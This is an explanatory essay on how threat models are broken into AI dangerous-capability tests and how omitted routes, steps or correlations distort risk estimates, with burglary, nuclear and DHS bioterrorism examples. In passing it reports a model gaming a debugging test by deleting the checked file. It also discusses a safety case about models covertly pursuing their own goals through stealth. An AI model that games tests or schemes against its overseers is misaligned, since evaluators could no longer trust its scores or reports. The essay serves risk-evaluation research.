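# Incomplete Threat Models Behind AI Hazard Indicators

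## How a threat model becomes a set of AI hazard indicators

Before a new AI system is released, its developers and outside testers try to learn whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or the spread of a dangerous pathogen. They can almost never stage the harm, so they describe how it might happen, split that description into smaller tasks, and test the system on them. An AI hazard indicator is a test of whether the system can perform, or help a person perform, one step toward the harm. Developers use the scores to decide whether to release the system and what safeguards it needs.

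What a score means therefore depends on earlier judgments about who might cause the harm, how they would go about it and which parts they would find hard. If those judgments are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong even when every test works properly.

### From a harm to a list of steps

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what means, and how severe the harm is. In a simple example, a stranger working alone enters a locked office building at night and steals a projector, and the company loses a few hundred dollars. A threat model includes an actor profile, which lists the skills, money, contacts and access that evaluators assume the actor has. Here, they assume the stranger has no key, no training and no friends on the staff.

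A route, which much of the literature calls a pathway, is one complete sequence of steps that ends in the harm. The stranger could learn when the building empties, pick the front lock, find the meeting room and carry the projector out. On another route, he could talk a cleaner into opening the door instead of picking the lock. A step is anything he must achieve for a particular route to succeed. The decomposition is the list of routes and their steps that evaluators derive from the threat model. If the building also has an unlatched back window that nobody wrote down, entering through it would be part of an unlisted route.

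Which steps matter depends on the actor profile. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who fears that software developers could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the developers already work at the site, researching it from outside is no longer a critical skill, because they know the place and would act from inside its network. They would instead need to be able to move from one machine to the next. Carter Musheno makes a similar point using the metaphor of a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, materials or expertise, and AI may supply some of the missing ones.

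Evaluators look for the bottleneck, the step that most limits the actor's success on a route, and seldom test every step. For the stranger, the bottleneck is probably the lock, since anyone can find a meeting room. For an indicator, evaluators might then give beginners a practice lock to open, with an AI system to coach only half of them. The AI system's uplift is the improvement in performance that comes from having access to it. An indicator battery is the set of indicators that evaluators use together to judge one kind of harm.

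Even the most formal threat modeling relies on judgment to choose which pathways to include. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which assigns a number to each step, starts from plausible pathways that modelers select from a larger space of risks. Some developers publish less detail about their pathways. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios as covering "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" to a catastrophe, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for not identifying the individual steps of each pathway more precisely. Calling a part essential is also a strong claim, because it implies that the catastrophe could not happen without that part.

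### From scores to a decision

According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google analyzes the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. If the assessment shows that a model has reached none of these levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

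That last move is a rule-out inference, the conclusion that a harm is out of reach because the AI system fails certain indicators. Suppose each workable route is a set of steps, R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ, and F is the set of steps at which the actor would still fail with the AI system's help. The harm is out of reach exactly when F includes at least one step from every Rᵢ. A set that does this is called a blocking set. Picking the lock and persuading the cleaner form a blocking set for the two routes on the projector list, but not once the window is included as a route. An AI system's failure on an indicator is only evidence that a step belongs in F, because the actor may manage that step some other way.

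Developers increasingly find that they cannot use a model's test failures to infer that a harm is out of reach. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra model had performed too well in preliminary tests to rule out the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or running sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Such a finding means that the failures needed to rule out the harm are now missing, but it does not establish that the harm is within reach.

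### Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two ways of testing for dangerous capabilities (a third simply compares a new model with an older one that developers already consider safe).

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has capabilities that experts believe would remove a barrier to severe harm. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops beginners from making a biological weapon, evaluators test whether the model can help beginners complete laboratory protocols. If it can't, the developer may conclude that the barrier remains. Evaluators commonly compare beginners who use the model with trained specialists, and can take it as evidence that the barrier remains if the beginners do much worse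 on the key technical tasks.

A threat simulation assessment is a kind of end-to-end test, which covers all or much of a threat scenario and is scored by whether participants reach the final goal. Beginners attempt a safe imitation of the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a simulation can support a finding of low risk without assuming that any particular capability is a bottleneck. The two methods are not always clearly distinct, and the choice between them often depends on how well experts understand the bottlenecks.

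Simulations are nonetheless uncommon. The Frontier Model Forum calls them extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model, so it suggests periodic studies of the general risk instead. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look worrying. Realistic trials with pathogens or live attacks also raise legal and safety problems, so even simulations use harmless substitutes.

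Bottleneck assessments often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists among their advantages that they are easy to repeat and allow comparison across models. For cyberattacks, it recommends bottleneck assessments of several tasks, including planning an attack, discovering a previously unknown flaw, writing complex malware and gaining higher privileges inside a system. It advises developers to read the results together.

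With a simulation, evaluators don't have to guess which step is hardest, but they still have to choose the scenario. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails in one simulation might still pose a risk in a slightly different one.

### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

Google DeepMind published a decomposition in 2025 that readers can follow from raw records to test scores. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They also used a larger set of records of ordinary cyber incidents. From this material they chose seven types of attack, giving priority to those with the greatest estimated impact and likelihood:

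- phishing, which tricks people with false messages
- malware, or malicious software
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands through a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about
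- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page

They divided attacks into phases using the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-phase model from the defense company Lockheed Martin. Then they looked for the phases that take the most resources, reasoning that AI does the most damage where it greatly reduces the resources attackers need.

To check its initial list of bottlenecks, the team selected thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much in direct expenses a median-skilled Google security expert would need to replicate each phase without AI tools. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

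| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the code | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
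| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

One case weighs heavily on the last row: without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives drops to 11%.

This definition of a bottleneck measures expense, whereas the Frontier Model Forum means a barrier that prevents severe harm. An expensive phase may not be a barrier if attackers can skip it, and some attackers may be unable to complete even a cheap one. The estimates also assume a competent professional, so they are little help in predicting where a beginner would get stuck.

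The 50 challenges came from a library that the testing company Pattern Labs had kept private so that models could not have memorized the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues picked challenges relevant to the bottlenecks they had found. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, and had 30 turns with one command per turn.

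An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tests, according to the results section (the introduction gives 12). Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which means staying hidden, 30% on malware development, about 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team judged from these tests of individual attack steps that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

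The first 50 challenges evidently did not cover all seven attack types on the original list. Phishing is one of the seven, yet none of the four skill groups in the results consists of persuading a person to open a message or hand over a password. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also describes a second set of 13 challenges, each of which simulates a full multi-stage attack, and says that this set expands coverage to all seven types. By then the older set could measure little further improvement, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of its 12 hardest challenges. The model completed none of the new ones, and Google concluded that it remained below the critical level.

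### Good tests, right steps, all routes

A low score on an indicator battery can mislead for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

The test may measure its step badly. It can understate ability if a practice lock is stiffer than the one on the front door, or if evaluators deny the model tools that a real attacker would have. It can also overstate ability. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task scored on whether the model's output matched a certain file; the model deleted the file, submitted nothing and earned a nearly perfect score. Testers can deal with such faults by designing better tasks and reading the transcripts, without revisiting the threat model.

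The evaluators may have listed the wrong steps in the attack. Suppose they test whether a thief can pick a perfect copy of a building's lock, but the staff prop the front door open every evening. The test result is accurate but irrelevant, because the thief can get in without picking the lock. The Frontier Model Forum gives a biological example. Experts have agreed that thinking up a novel threat is one bottleneck, but a model that fails at it may still help an attacker in ways nobody has evaluated.

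A threat model may also get the steps right for every route it lists but leave out a route. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind framework as covering every phase of the attack chain. That claim is about steps, so a set of tests that covers every phase of the standard chain can still miss an attack that follows a different sequence or starts from access the attacker already has.

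The last two faults lie in the threat model and its decomposition, so better measurement won't fix them, and finding them takes a different kind of check. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about models that might covertly pursue their own goals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The threat model in this one assumes that a model needs both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers draw up their own risk pathways and compare them with the developer's.

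### What a complete list can mean

A literally complete decomposition would contain every conceivable route to a harm, and nobody has one for a serious harm. Gekker and colleagues say that defining all threat models in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining them as the tests develop. They add that even for the single skill of finding software flaws, a set of tests containing every meaningfully different flaw would be essentially impractical. Such a set would also go out of date, because attackers keep trying new techniques.

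Under a narrower standard, a threat model must include every route open to a given actor profile. For example, a patient person could list every door and window available to a stranger with no key and no friends inside a building. The list is complete only for that stranger, and stops being complete if he befriends someone with a key card. What a threat model covers therefore depends largely on the chosen profile. The Frontier Model Forum observed in its 2026 report that company frameworks mostly address help for low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be the most able to cause great harm.

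The third standard is that the list has enough routes for the decision at hand. Google's "main foreseeable paths" fit this description, as do seven attack types chosen for impact and likelihood. A developer can justify adding safeguards with one workable route that the model brings within reach, even if the rest of the list is unfinished. But to justify releasing a model without safeguards, the developer needs a blocking set for every route that could carry a serious share of the risk, including routes that the threat modelers did not foresee. Google builds a safety margin into its decisions partly to allow for the limits of its threat modeling. Setting that margin requires some estimate of how much the list leaves out.

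## What a missing route or step does to the risk estimate

To steal a projector from an office, a burglar must complete every step of his route, such as picking the front lock and finding the meeting room, but he needs only one route to work. The steps within a route are therefore joined by AND, and the routes are joined by OR. Leaving out a step tends to make the risk estimate too high, while leaving out a route tends to make it too low.

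A fault tree traces a system's failure back to combinations of broken parts. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to analyze a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga in *Fault Tree Analysis*. An attack tree has the same form, with the attacker's goal at the top and individual actions at the bottom. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) give the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. He can steal a notebook, with a 0.07 chance of success, or he can intercept transactions and break their weak encryption, with chances of 0.95 and 0.01. The second route needs both steps to succeed, so its chance is their product, 0.0095. Stealing the notebook is therefore about seven times as likely to work, even though one of the two technical steps is almost certain to succeed.

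If the steps of a route succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing it is the product of their chances:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If the routes are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

### Failures that block every route

To check whether a set of failures is a blocking set, evaluators can suppose that the actor fails at those steps and succeeds at everything else. If he can't complete any route, he can't cause the harm. Neither can anyone who fails at those steps and others, because in a standard tree an extra success never prevents the harm. Ruijters and Stoelinga call this property coherence.

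Suppose the evaluators list one route, with steps a, b and c, and miss another, with steps a and d. Step a is the only one where failure by itself rules out the harm, because both routes require it. An actor who fails at b or c can still cause the harm by completing a and d. Evaluators who rely on their list would wrongly conclude that failure at any one of a, b or c rules out the harm.

So evaluators who find that the actor fails at step a reach the right conclusion even though they have never thought of the other route. A missing route invalidates a rule-out inference only if it avoids every step at which the actor fails. Failure at a widely shared step is therefore more reassuring than failure at a step peculiar to one route. But evaluators can't check whether an unlisted route includes the shared step. They need an independent reason to think that every route must include it, such as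 the fact that nobody can carry off a projector without reaching it.

Software can find every blocking set in a tree by swapping the ANDs and ORs and then searching the swapped version for complete routes. The result covers only the routes that somebody put into the tree.

### The burglary in numbers

Suppose the burglary has these steps, each independent of the others:

- **a:** find a time when the building is empty (0.9)
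- **b:** pick the front lock (0.05)
- **c:** find the meeting room (0.8)
- **d:** climb through the back window, which opens straight into the meeting room (0.3)

The evaluators list only the route through the front door and calculate its chance as 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036, or about 1 in 28. The route through the window has a chance of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, 7.5 times as high.

The true risk depends on what the burglar knows and how persistent he is. If he knows about both routes and takes the better one, it is 0.27. If he tries the window whenever the front-door route fails, it is higher. He needs an empty building either way, so step a should enter the calculation once:

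0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)(1 − 0.3)] ≈ 0.295

Applying the formula for independent routes to the two route totals, 0.036 and 0.27, would treat step a as two independent events. The formula gives 0.296, so the error is small here, but it can be large elsewhere. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The correct result is 0.1, but multiplying the inputs as if they were independent gives 0.01.

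The figure of 0.295 also assumes that a failed attempt at the lock doesn't wake a guard. Sometimes choosing one route rules out the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of an intruder who can smuggle out data through a hidden network channel or with an insider's USB stick, but can't switch after choosing because of the risk of exposure. A burglar who also couldn't switch, and who chose between door and window by tossing a coin, would have a 0.153 chance of success, halfway between the chances for the two routes.

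Now suppose the company fits a perfect lock, which cuts b to zero. The evaluators' estimate falls from 0.036 to zero, but the true chance is still 0.27. The lock changes nothing for a burglar who was always going to use the window. For one who would have tried both routes, it lowers the chance from 0.295 to 0.27, a cut of about 9%. These figures assume that no burglar changes his plans because of the new lock.

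Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that partial sets of scenarios are still valuable for comparing interventions. The burglary example suggests a limit to this. Judging by the list, a safeguard that completely stopped any one of a, b or c would cut the risk to zero, so the evaluators would probably buy the cheapest, even though only stopping a would work.

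Missing routes can matter even when each is harder than the window. Ruijters and Stoelinga calculate that ten independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, give a total chance of 0.65. Evaluators who had found only one of them would report 0.1, which is right for a burglar who makes a single attempt but far too low for one who tries all ten.

### What a pass or a failure can show

A burglar coached by an AI system may pass an indicator for each of steps a, b and c and still be unable to steal the projector, because there may be an alarm that nobody listed. Even if the list of steps is right, good scores on each step can still leave a modest overall chance of success. Five independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.8 all succeed with probability 0.33. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability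 scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. They add that analyses based on capabilities alone often miss the attacker's behavior and the specifics of the target.

Failing the indicator for step b doesn't prove safety either. At most, it is evidence against the front-door route, and it is irrelevant to the window. A poor score also doesn't make the front-door route impossible. With b at 0.05, that route succeeds 3.6% of the time, so a burglar who made twenty independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out the harm, evaluators need a chance of success per attempt that is very close to zero, or some reason to think that attempts will be few.

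One sound route can show that a harm is within reach, but ruling the harm out requires the whole list of routes. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to map every path to a harm, because their purpose is to gather enough evidence to support a claim of safety. A developer whose safety case relies on failed indicators must therefore show separately that the list of routes is good enough.

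### Which way each error pushes the estimate

Each row below makes one change to the burglary. The evaluators' estimate is 0.036 throughout.

| Error | What the evaluators got wrong | True chance | Effect on the estimate | Conclusion it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted route | There is also an unlatched window | 0.27 to 0.295 | Too low | The harm is out of reach |
| Omitted step | The burglar must also disable an alarm (0.5) | 0.018 | Too high | The harm is within reach |
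| Step wrongly called necessary | Staff leave the front door open | 0.72 | Too low | The harm is out of reach |
| Actor profile too weak | The burglar is a trained locksmith (b is 0.9) | 0.648 | Too low | The harm is out of reach |
| Actor profile too strong | The burglar has no chance to watch the building (a is 0.2) | 0.008 | Too high | The harm is within reach |

Omitting a route can't make the estimate too high, because another option can't reduce the actor's chance of success. This is why Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. The bound holds only if the figures for the listed routes are right.

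Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps one example scenario for each of six kinds of catastrophe. These scenarios help identify where safeguards might go, but estimating their probabilities and adding them up would give only a lower bound on the total risk, with no indication of how much higher the total is.

A missing route can lower the estimate by hiding both additional attempts and a higher chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. It notes that more people may try when success is likelier, although its own models leave this link out. Suppose ten burglars a year would try the front door, each with a 3.6% chance of success, but twenty would try if they knew about the window, where the chance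 is 27%. Evaluators who missed the window would expect 0.36 thefts a year. If all twenty burglars used it, the expected number would be 5.4, fifteen times as many.

Omitting a step can instead make the risk estimate too high. Including the step would multiply the estimate by another probability, which is at most 1, so the true figure can only be the same or lower. The alarm halves the burglar's chance of success, so evaluators who forgot it would be too ready to call the theft feasible.

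Treating a step as necessary when it isn't leaves out the route to harm that skips that step. Google DeepMind's assumption that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm may be an example. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment. It also describes staff relying too heavily on a model, which weakens the company's safety arrangements and leaves openings for a later model to exploit. If the paper is right, a model that fails every stealth test could still cause severe harm, because failing those tests would rule out only harm that depends on stealth.

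Counting one obstacle twice has a similar effect. If evaluators list "pick the lock" and "get through the front door" as separate steps at 0.05 each, the estimate drops from 0.036 to 0.0018, although the burglar faces no new obstacle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tells modelers to leave out steps that repeat an earlier obstacle or that would help the attacker but aren't necessary.

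It also warns that splitting steps more finely can create omissions. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can rely on a general sense of how often they succeed by any method. When modelers replace that question with a set of specific methods, the estimate no longer covers the methods they didn't think of. The finer steps are, however, easier to estimate and to match with individual benchmarks.

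A wrong actor profile can affect every step, so it can make the estimate too high at one step and too low at another. A locksmith from out of town would be better than expected at step b and worse at step a. Combining the two changes from the table makes his chance 0.144, four times the estimate.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

So far we have treated the steps as independent. Suppose a route has five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the actor completes the route about 3% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, he completes it 50% of the time. The risk is 16 times higher in the second case, yet every indicator could give the same score in both.

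Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose half of all actors are skilled, with a 0.8 chance of completing each step, and half are unskilled, with a 0.2 chance. The average chance at each step is still 0.5, but the skilled half account for nearly all the successes, and the average chance of completing all five steps is 0.16, more than five times the figure for independent steps.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, and call the assumption "rarely justified." They expect AI capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of a scenario, since a model that helps write malware is also likely to help evade detection. Modeling these correlations properly is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Estimating so many correlations from little data can add more uncertainty than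 it removes.

One partial remedy is to estimate the chance of success at each step given success at all the earlier ones. The product of these estimates is correct even when the steps are linked. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks its experts for estimates of this kind. An indicator battery usually can't supply them directly, because evaluators tend to test each step from a fresh start and so learn only how often it succeeds overall.

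Positive correlation raises the chance of completing every step in a route, but it lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds. Ten independent routes with a 0.1 chance of success each give a total of 0.65. If all ten succeed or fail together, the total is only 0.1, because an actor who fails on one route would fail on the others too. An evaluator who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of success on each route and overestimate how much having several routes adds to the total, and which error is larger depends on the case.

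No one can find these links by studying the tree, either. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a part and its spare from the same manufacturer, which might share a defect and fail together. Experts have to recognize such a common cause themselves and add it to the tree as a separate event. In an attack, the actor's general skill is an obvious candidate.

### When the errors point both ways

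A real decomposition is likely to contain several errors, and knowing the direction of each one isn't enough to tell whether the overall estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the building has an unlisted window and an unlisted alarm that protects every entrance. If the burglar can disable the alarm half the time, his chance is 0.295 × 0.5, or about 0.15, and the estimate of 0.036 is much too low. If he can disable it only one time in ten, his chance is about 0.03 and the estimate is slightly too high.

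Nuclear engineers ran into this problem too. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance that a reactor core would melt, using fault trees together with event trees that follow an accident forward from its start. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They found that the study did not account for how operators adapt during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant, which made its estimates too high. It also handled common causes of failure poorly and may have missed some accident sequences, which made the estimates too low. The reviewers could not say whether the overall figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its margin of error.

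Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They considered it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense, so they proposed instead that analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. Those contributions must be small in total, because many small ones can add up to a large risk, as with the ten routes at 0.1.

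The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now treats omissions as a separate kind of uncertainty. Its guidance distinguishes the randomness of events inside a model, such as whether a pump fails, from gaps in the analyst's knowledge, which include missing accident sequences. Simulating the front-door burglary a million times can give a very precise range around 0.036, but that range will still exclude burglaries through the window. The guidance instead describes how to put a cautious upper limit on the part of the risk that a model leaves out.

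Risk modelers can also add a "leak" term, the chance that the harm happens in a way the model doesn't include. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that it has not included every path, but sets this term to zero for simplicity. With an independent leak of 0.05, the burglary estimate would start at 0.084, and a perfect lock would reduce it to 0.05 instead of zero. That is still far below the true 0.27, because 0.05 was only a guess about routes that nobody had found.

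## When attackers switch to another route

The chance that an attacker tries a route depends on how it compares with every other route he knows about. Fitting a better lock to an office door can make a burglary through the window more likely, because a burglar who finds the door harder to open may reconsider his options. By contrast, strengthening one pump in a nuclear plant doesn't make another pump more likely to fail. The calculations so far have mostly treated the attacker's plans as fixed.

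*Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways attackers can respond to a new defense. They can switch to a different weapon, or they can escalate by modifying the original one to overcome the defense. Either response can put them on a route the evaluators never listed.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide biodefense spending. DHS ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors.

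Its analysts built a branching event tree with 17 stages, beginning with how often terrorists start an attack and ending with whether anyone detects it. The attacker chooses at 12 stages, and the other five are chances to stop or detect him. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches. For each agent, the analysts multiplied together the probabilities along each path and the expected deaths, then added up the results.

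DHS ran the tree separately for each agent. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, each agent could in theory have as many as 350 million paths, a count that seems to include ten levels of final harm. The trees DHS solved were far smaller because many paths ended early, when the attacker failed or the authorities caught him. One agent had 1,184 scenarios, and the largest tree had 192,928.

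None of these scenarios involved more than one agent, so they left out any attack that combined two. DHS also treated each of the attacker's decisions as a random event, like the failure of a valve. Its experts judged in advance how likely the attacker was to choose each target and each agent, and those probabilities stayed the same when the defenses changed.

### The committee's criticism

At DHS's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to review the work. Its final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), objected most strongly to how DHS had handled attackers' choices. The committee wrote that for problems this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

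The committee considered what would happen if scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than anyone had thought. A terrorist who heard the news might well change his plans, but every probability in the DHS tree would stay the same.

Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, all of whom had served on the committee, illustrated the point with the September 11 attacks in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Had experts used the DHS method before the attacks, they would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant, although the attackers had simply chosen the plan that suited their goals. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because any single scenario in a large tree is unlikely, and the probabilities of all the scenarios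 still add up to the chance of some attack. The more serious fault is that the experts may spread that total over the wrong scenarios and then fail to redistribute it when the defenses change.

The committee also criticized DHS for reporting each agent's risk only as a share of the total. It described a hypothetical in which cheap detectors and better emergency procedures cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level, yet none of the figures in the DHS results would change. Shares therefore can't show whether a defense has lowered the total risk or only moved it from one agent to another.

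The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

### The department's reply

In a long technical review of a draft of the report, DHS (2008) accepted many of the recommendations but rejected the conclusion that the assessment was unfit for use. It pointed out that the committee's own interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete."

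DHS argued that its experts had already allowed for intelligent adversaries. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and how they make decisions before giving their probabilities, so a single number could sum up that reasoning. According to DHS, one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The argument works for the defenses the analysts had in mind when they gave their numbers, but it doesn't explain how those numbers would change after the government stockpiled a new vaccine.

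DHS also objected to the committee's alternative, models in which terrorists choose whatever does the most damage, because terrorists would not know what that was. Even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modeling, couldn't always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had data on those.

DHS said that a simpler analysis it ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This offers some reassurance about the ranking as of 2006, but both analyses ranked current risks, so they could agree closely and both be wrong about how attackers will respond to the next defense.

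Barry Ezell, an Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a center for terrorism research at the University of Southern California, defended event trees in a letter and technical note that DHS attached to its reply. They had polled seven experts in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using event trees alone, but wanted to supplement them with other methods rather than replace them. The experts were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so they were judging the method in general.

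The note acknowledges that terrorists adapt. It proposes that analysts estimate the probabilities given current defenses, then estimate them again whenever the defenses change. If analysts did this, fixed probabilities would do little harm. But the DHS tree used at least 5,448 distinct probabilities for each agent, so asking the experts for new estimates after every change would take a huge amount of work.

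### An attacker who picks the worst outcome

The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree. As the National Research Council describes it, analysts keep probabilities for events that the attacker doesn't control, such as whether the authorities catch him. For his own choices, they instead assume that he takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. They work backward from his last choice, using each result to determine the choice before it.

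In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) developed this into a model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks an attack, and the defender responds. Their example uses invented data, so it illustrates the method but does not show which agents are most dangerous.

A burglar with three offices to choose from shows how the ranking changes. The expected losses below already include his chance of getting in.

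| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if he chooses it | $1,000 | $600 | $400 | |
| Experts' probability that he chooses it | 10% | 60% | 30% | |
| Risk with those fixed probabilities | $100 | $360 | $120 | $580 |
| Risk if he picks the greatest loss | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

With fixed probabilities, office 2 is the greatest risk and office 1 the smallest. If the burglar chooses the best option instead, office 1 carries all the risk. Parnell and colleagues warn that treating an adversary's decisions as chance can change the order of the risks and may make them look too small.

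Suppose the company can afford one guard, who would cut the expected loss at office 1 to $300 or at office 2 to $100. With fixed probabilities, a guard saves $300 at office 2 but only $70 at office 1, so the company should protect office 2. Against an optimizing burglar, a guard at office 2 saves nothing, because the burglar would choose office 1 anyway. A guard at office 1 saves $400, since the burglar moves to office 2 and takes $600 instead of $1,000. An analyst who knew the burglar would choose office 1 but forgot that he could switch would expect that guard to save $700.

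The objection from DHS applies here too. If the burglar believes a false rumor that office 2 is the richest, he will go there and the guard at office 1 will be wasted. The committee accepted that its models were very conservative and thought this was good management. A guard at office 1 does keep the expected loss to at most $600 whichever office the burglar picks, whereas a guard at office 2 leaves it as high as $1,000. Whether that limit is the right priority depends on how much the burglar is likely to know.

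### What the attacker can find out

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and others repeated their case in a 2010 journal article. Two former committee members, Brown and Cox, responded in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that even well-trained, unbiased experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers act on their own knowledge.

In the paper's first main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. An attacker with no more information will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

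But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail, in which case he tries A. Concentrating on B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The defender knows the same things about A and B as before, and only the attacker's opportunity to do research has changed.

Brown and Cox's numbers imply that the defender faces more risk when the attacker can research both plans than when he can research neither. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Brown and Cox nevertheless say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then gives up if neither would work.

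Another of their examples uses invented records of past attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

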